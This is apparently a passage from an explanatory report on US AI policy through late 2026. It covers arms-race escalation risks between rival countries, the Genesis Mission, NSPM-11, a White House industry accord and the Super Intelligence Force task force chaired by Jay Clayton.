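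A crash program could also alarm a rival into acting first. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one of them permanently behind. The weaker country has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but it has more reason to strike early if it expects the other side to gain a sudden and decisive advantage. Secrecy could make this worse, because the weaker country would have to guess how close its rival was to that advantage.

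### What the US government had done by late 2026

The government had chosen to work with companies, at least in public. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. It brings together federal agencies, technology companies and universities to turn government data into scientific discoveries (Beaumont, 2025, *Trump orders 'Genesis Mission' for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*). His June 2026 executive order set up secret tests of models' hacking abilities but explicitly did not authorize mandatory licenses for new models.

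Three days after that order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It told military and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to develop their own where commercial products were unsuitable. It called for a plan including high-security AI computing facilities, and offered companies help with protecting their models and vetting their staff. It also told agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. This suggests that many officials had worse models than ordinary customers did, which would be odd if the government were far ahead in secret. But the memorandum also called for a classified annex, so outsiders can't know everything it ordered.

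Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the White House announced an accord with AI companies on September 29 and that the vice president praised cooperation over regulation. On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, reports that Clayton told The Wall Street Journal "the risk of not being first is high" and has rejected calls from the heads of several AI companies for a coordinated slowdown.

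Unlike the Manhattan Project, the White House's AI task force plans to consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It formally adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, first reported the adoption. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, but it discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. One of its vice chairs, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other breaches.
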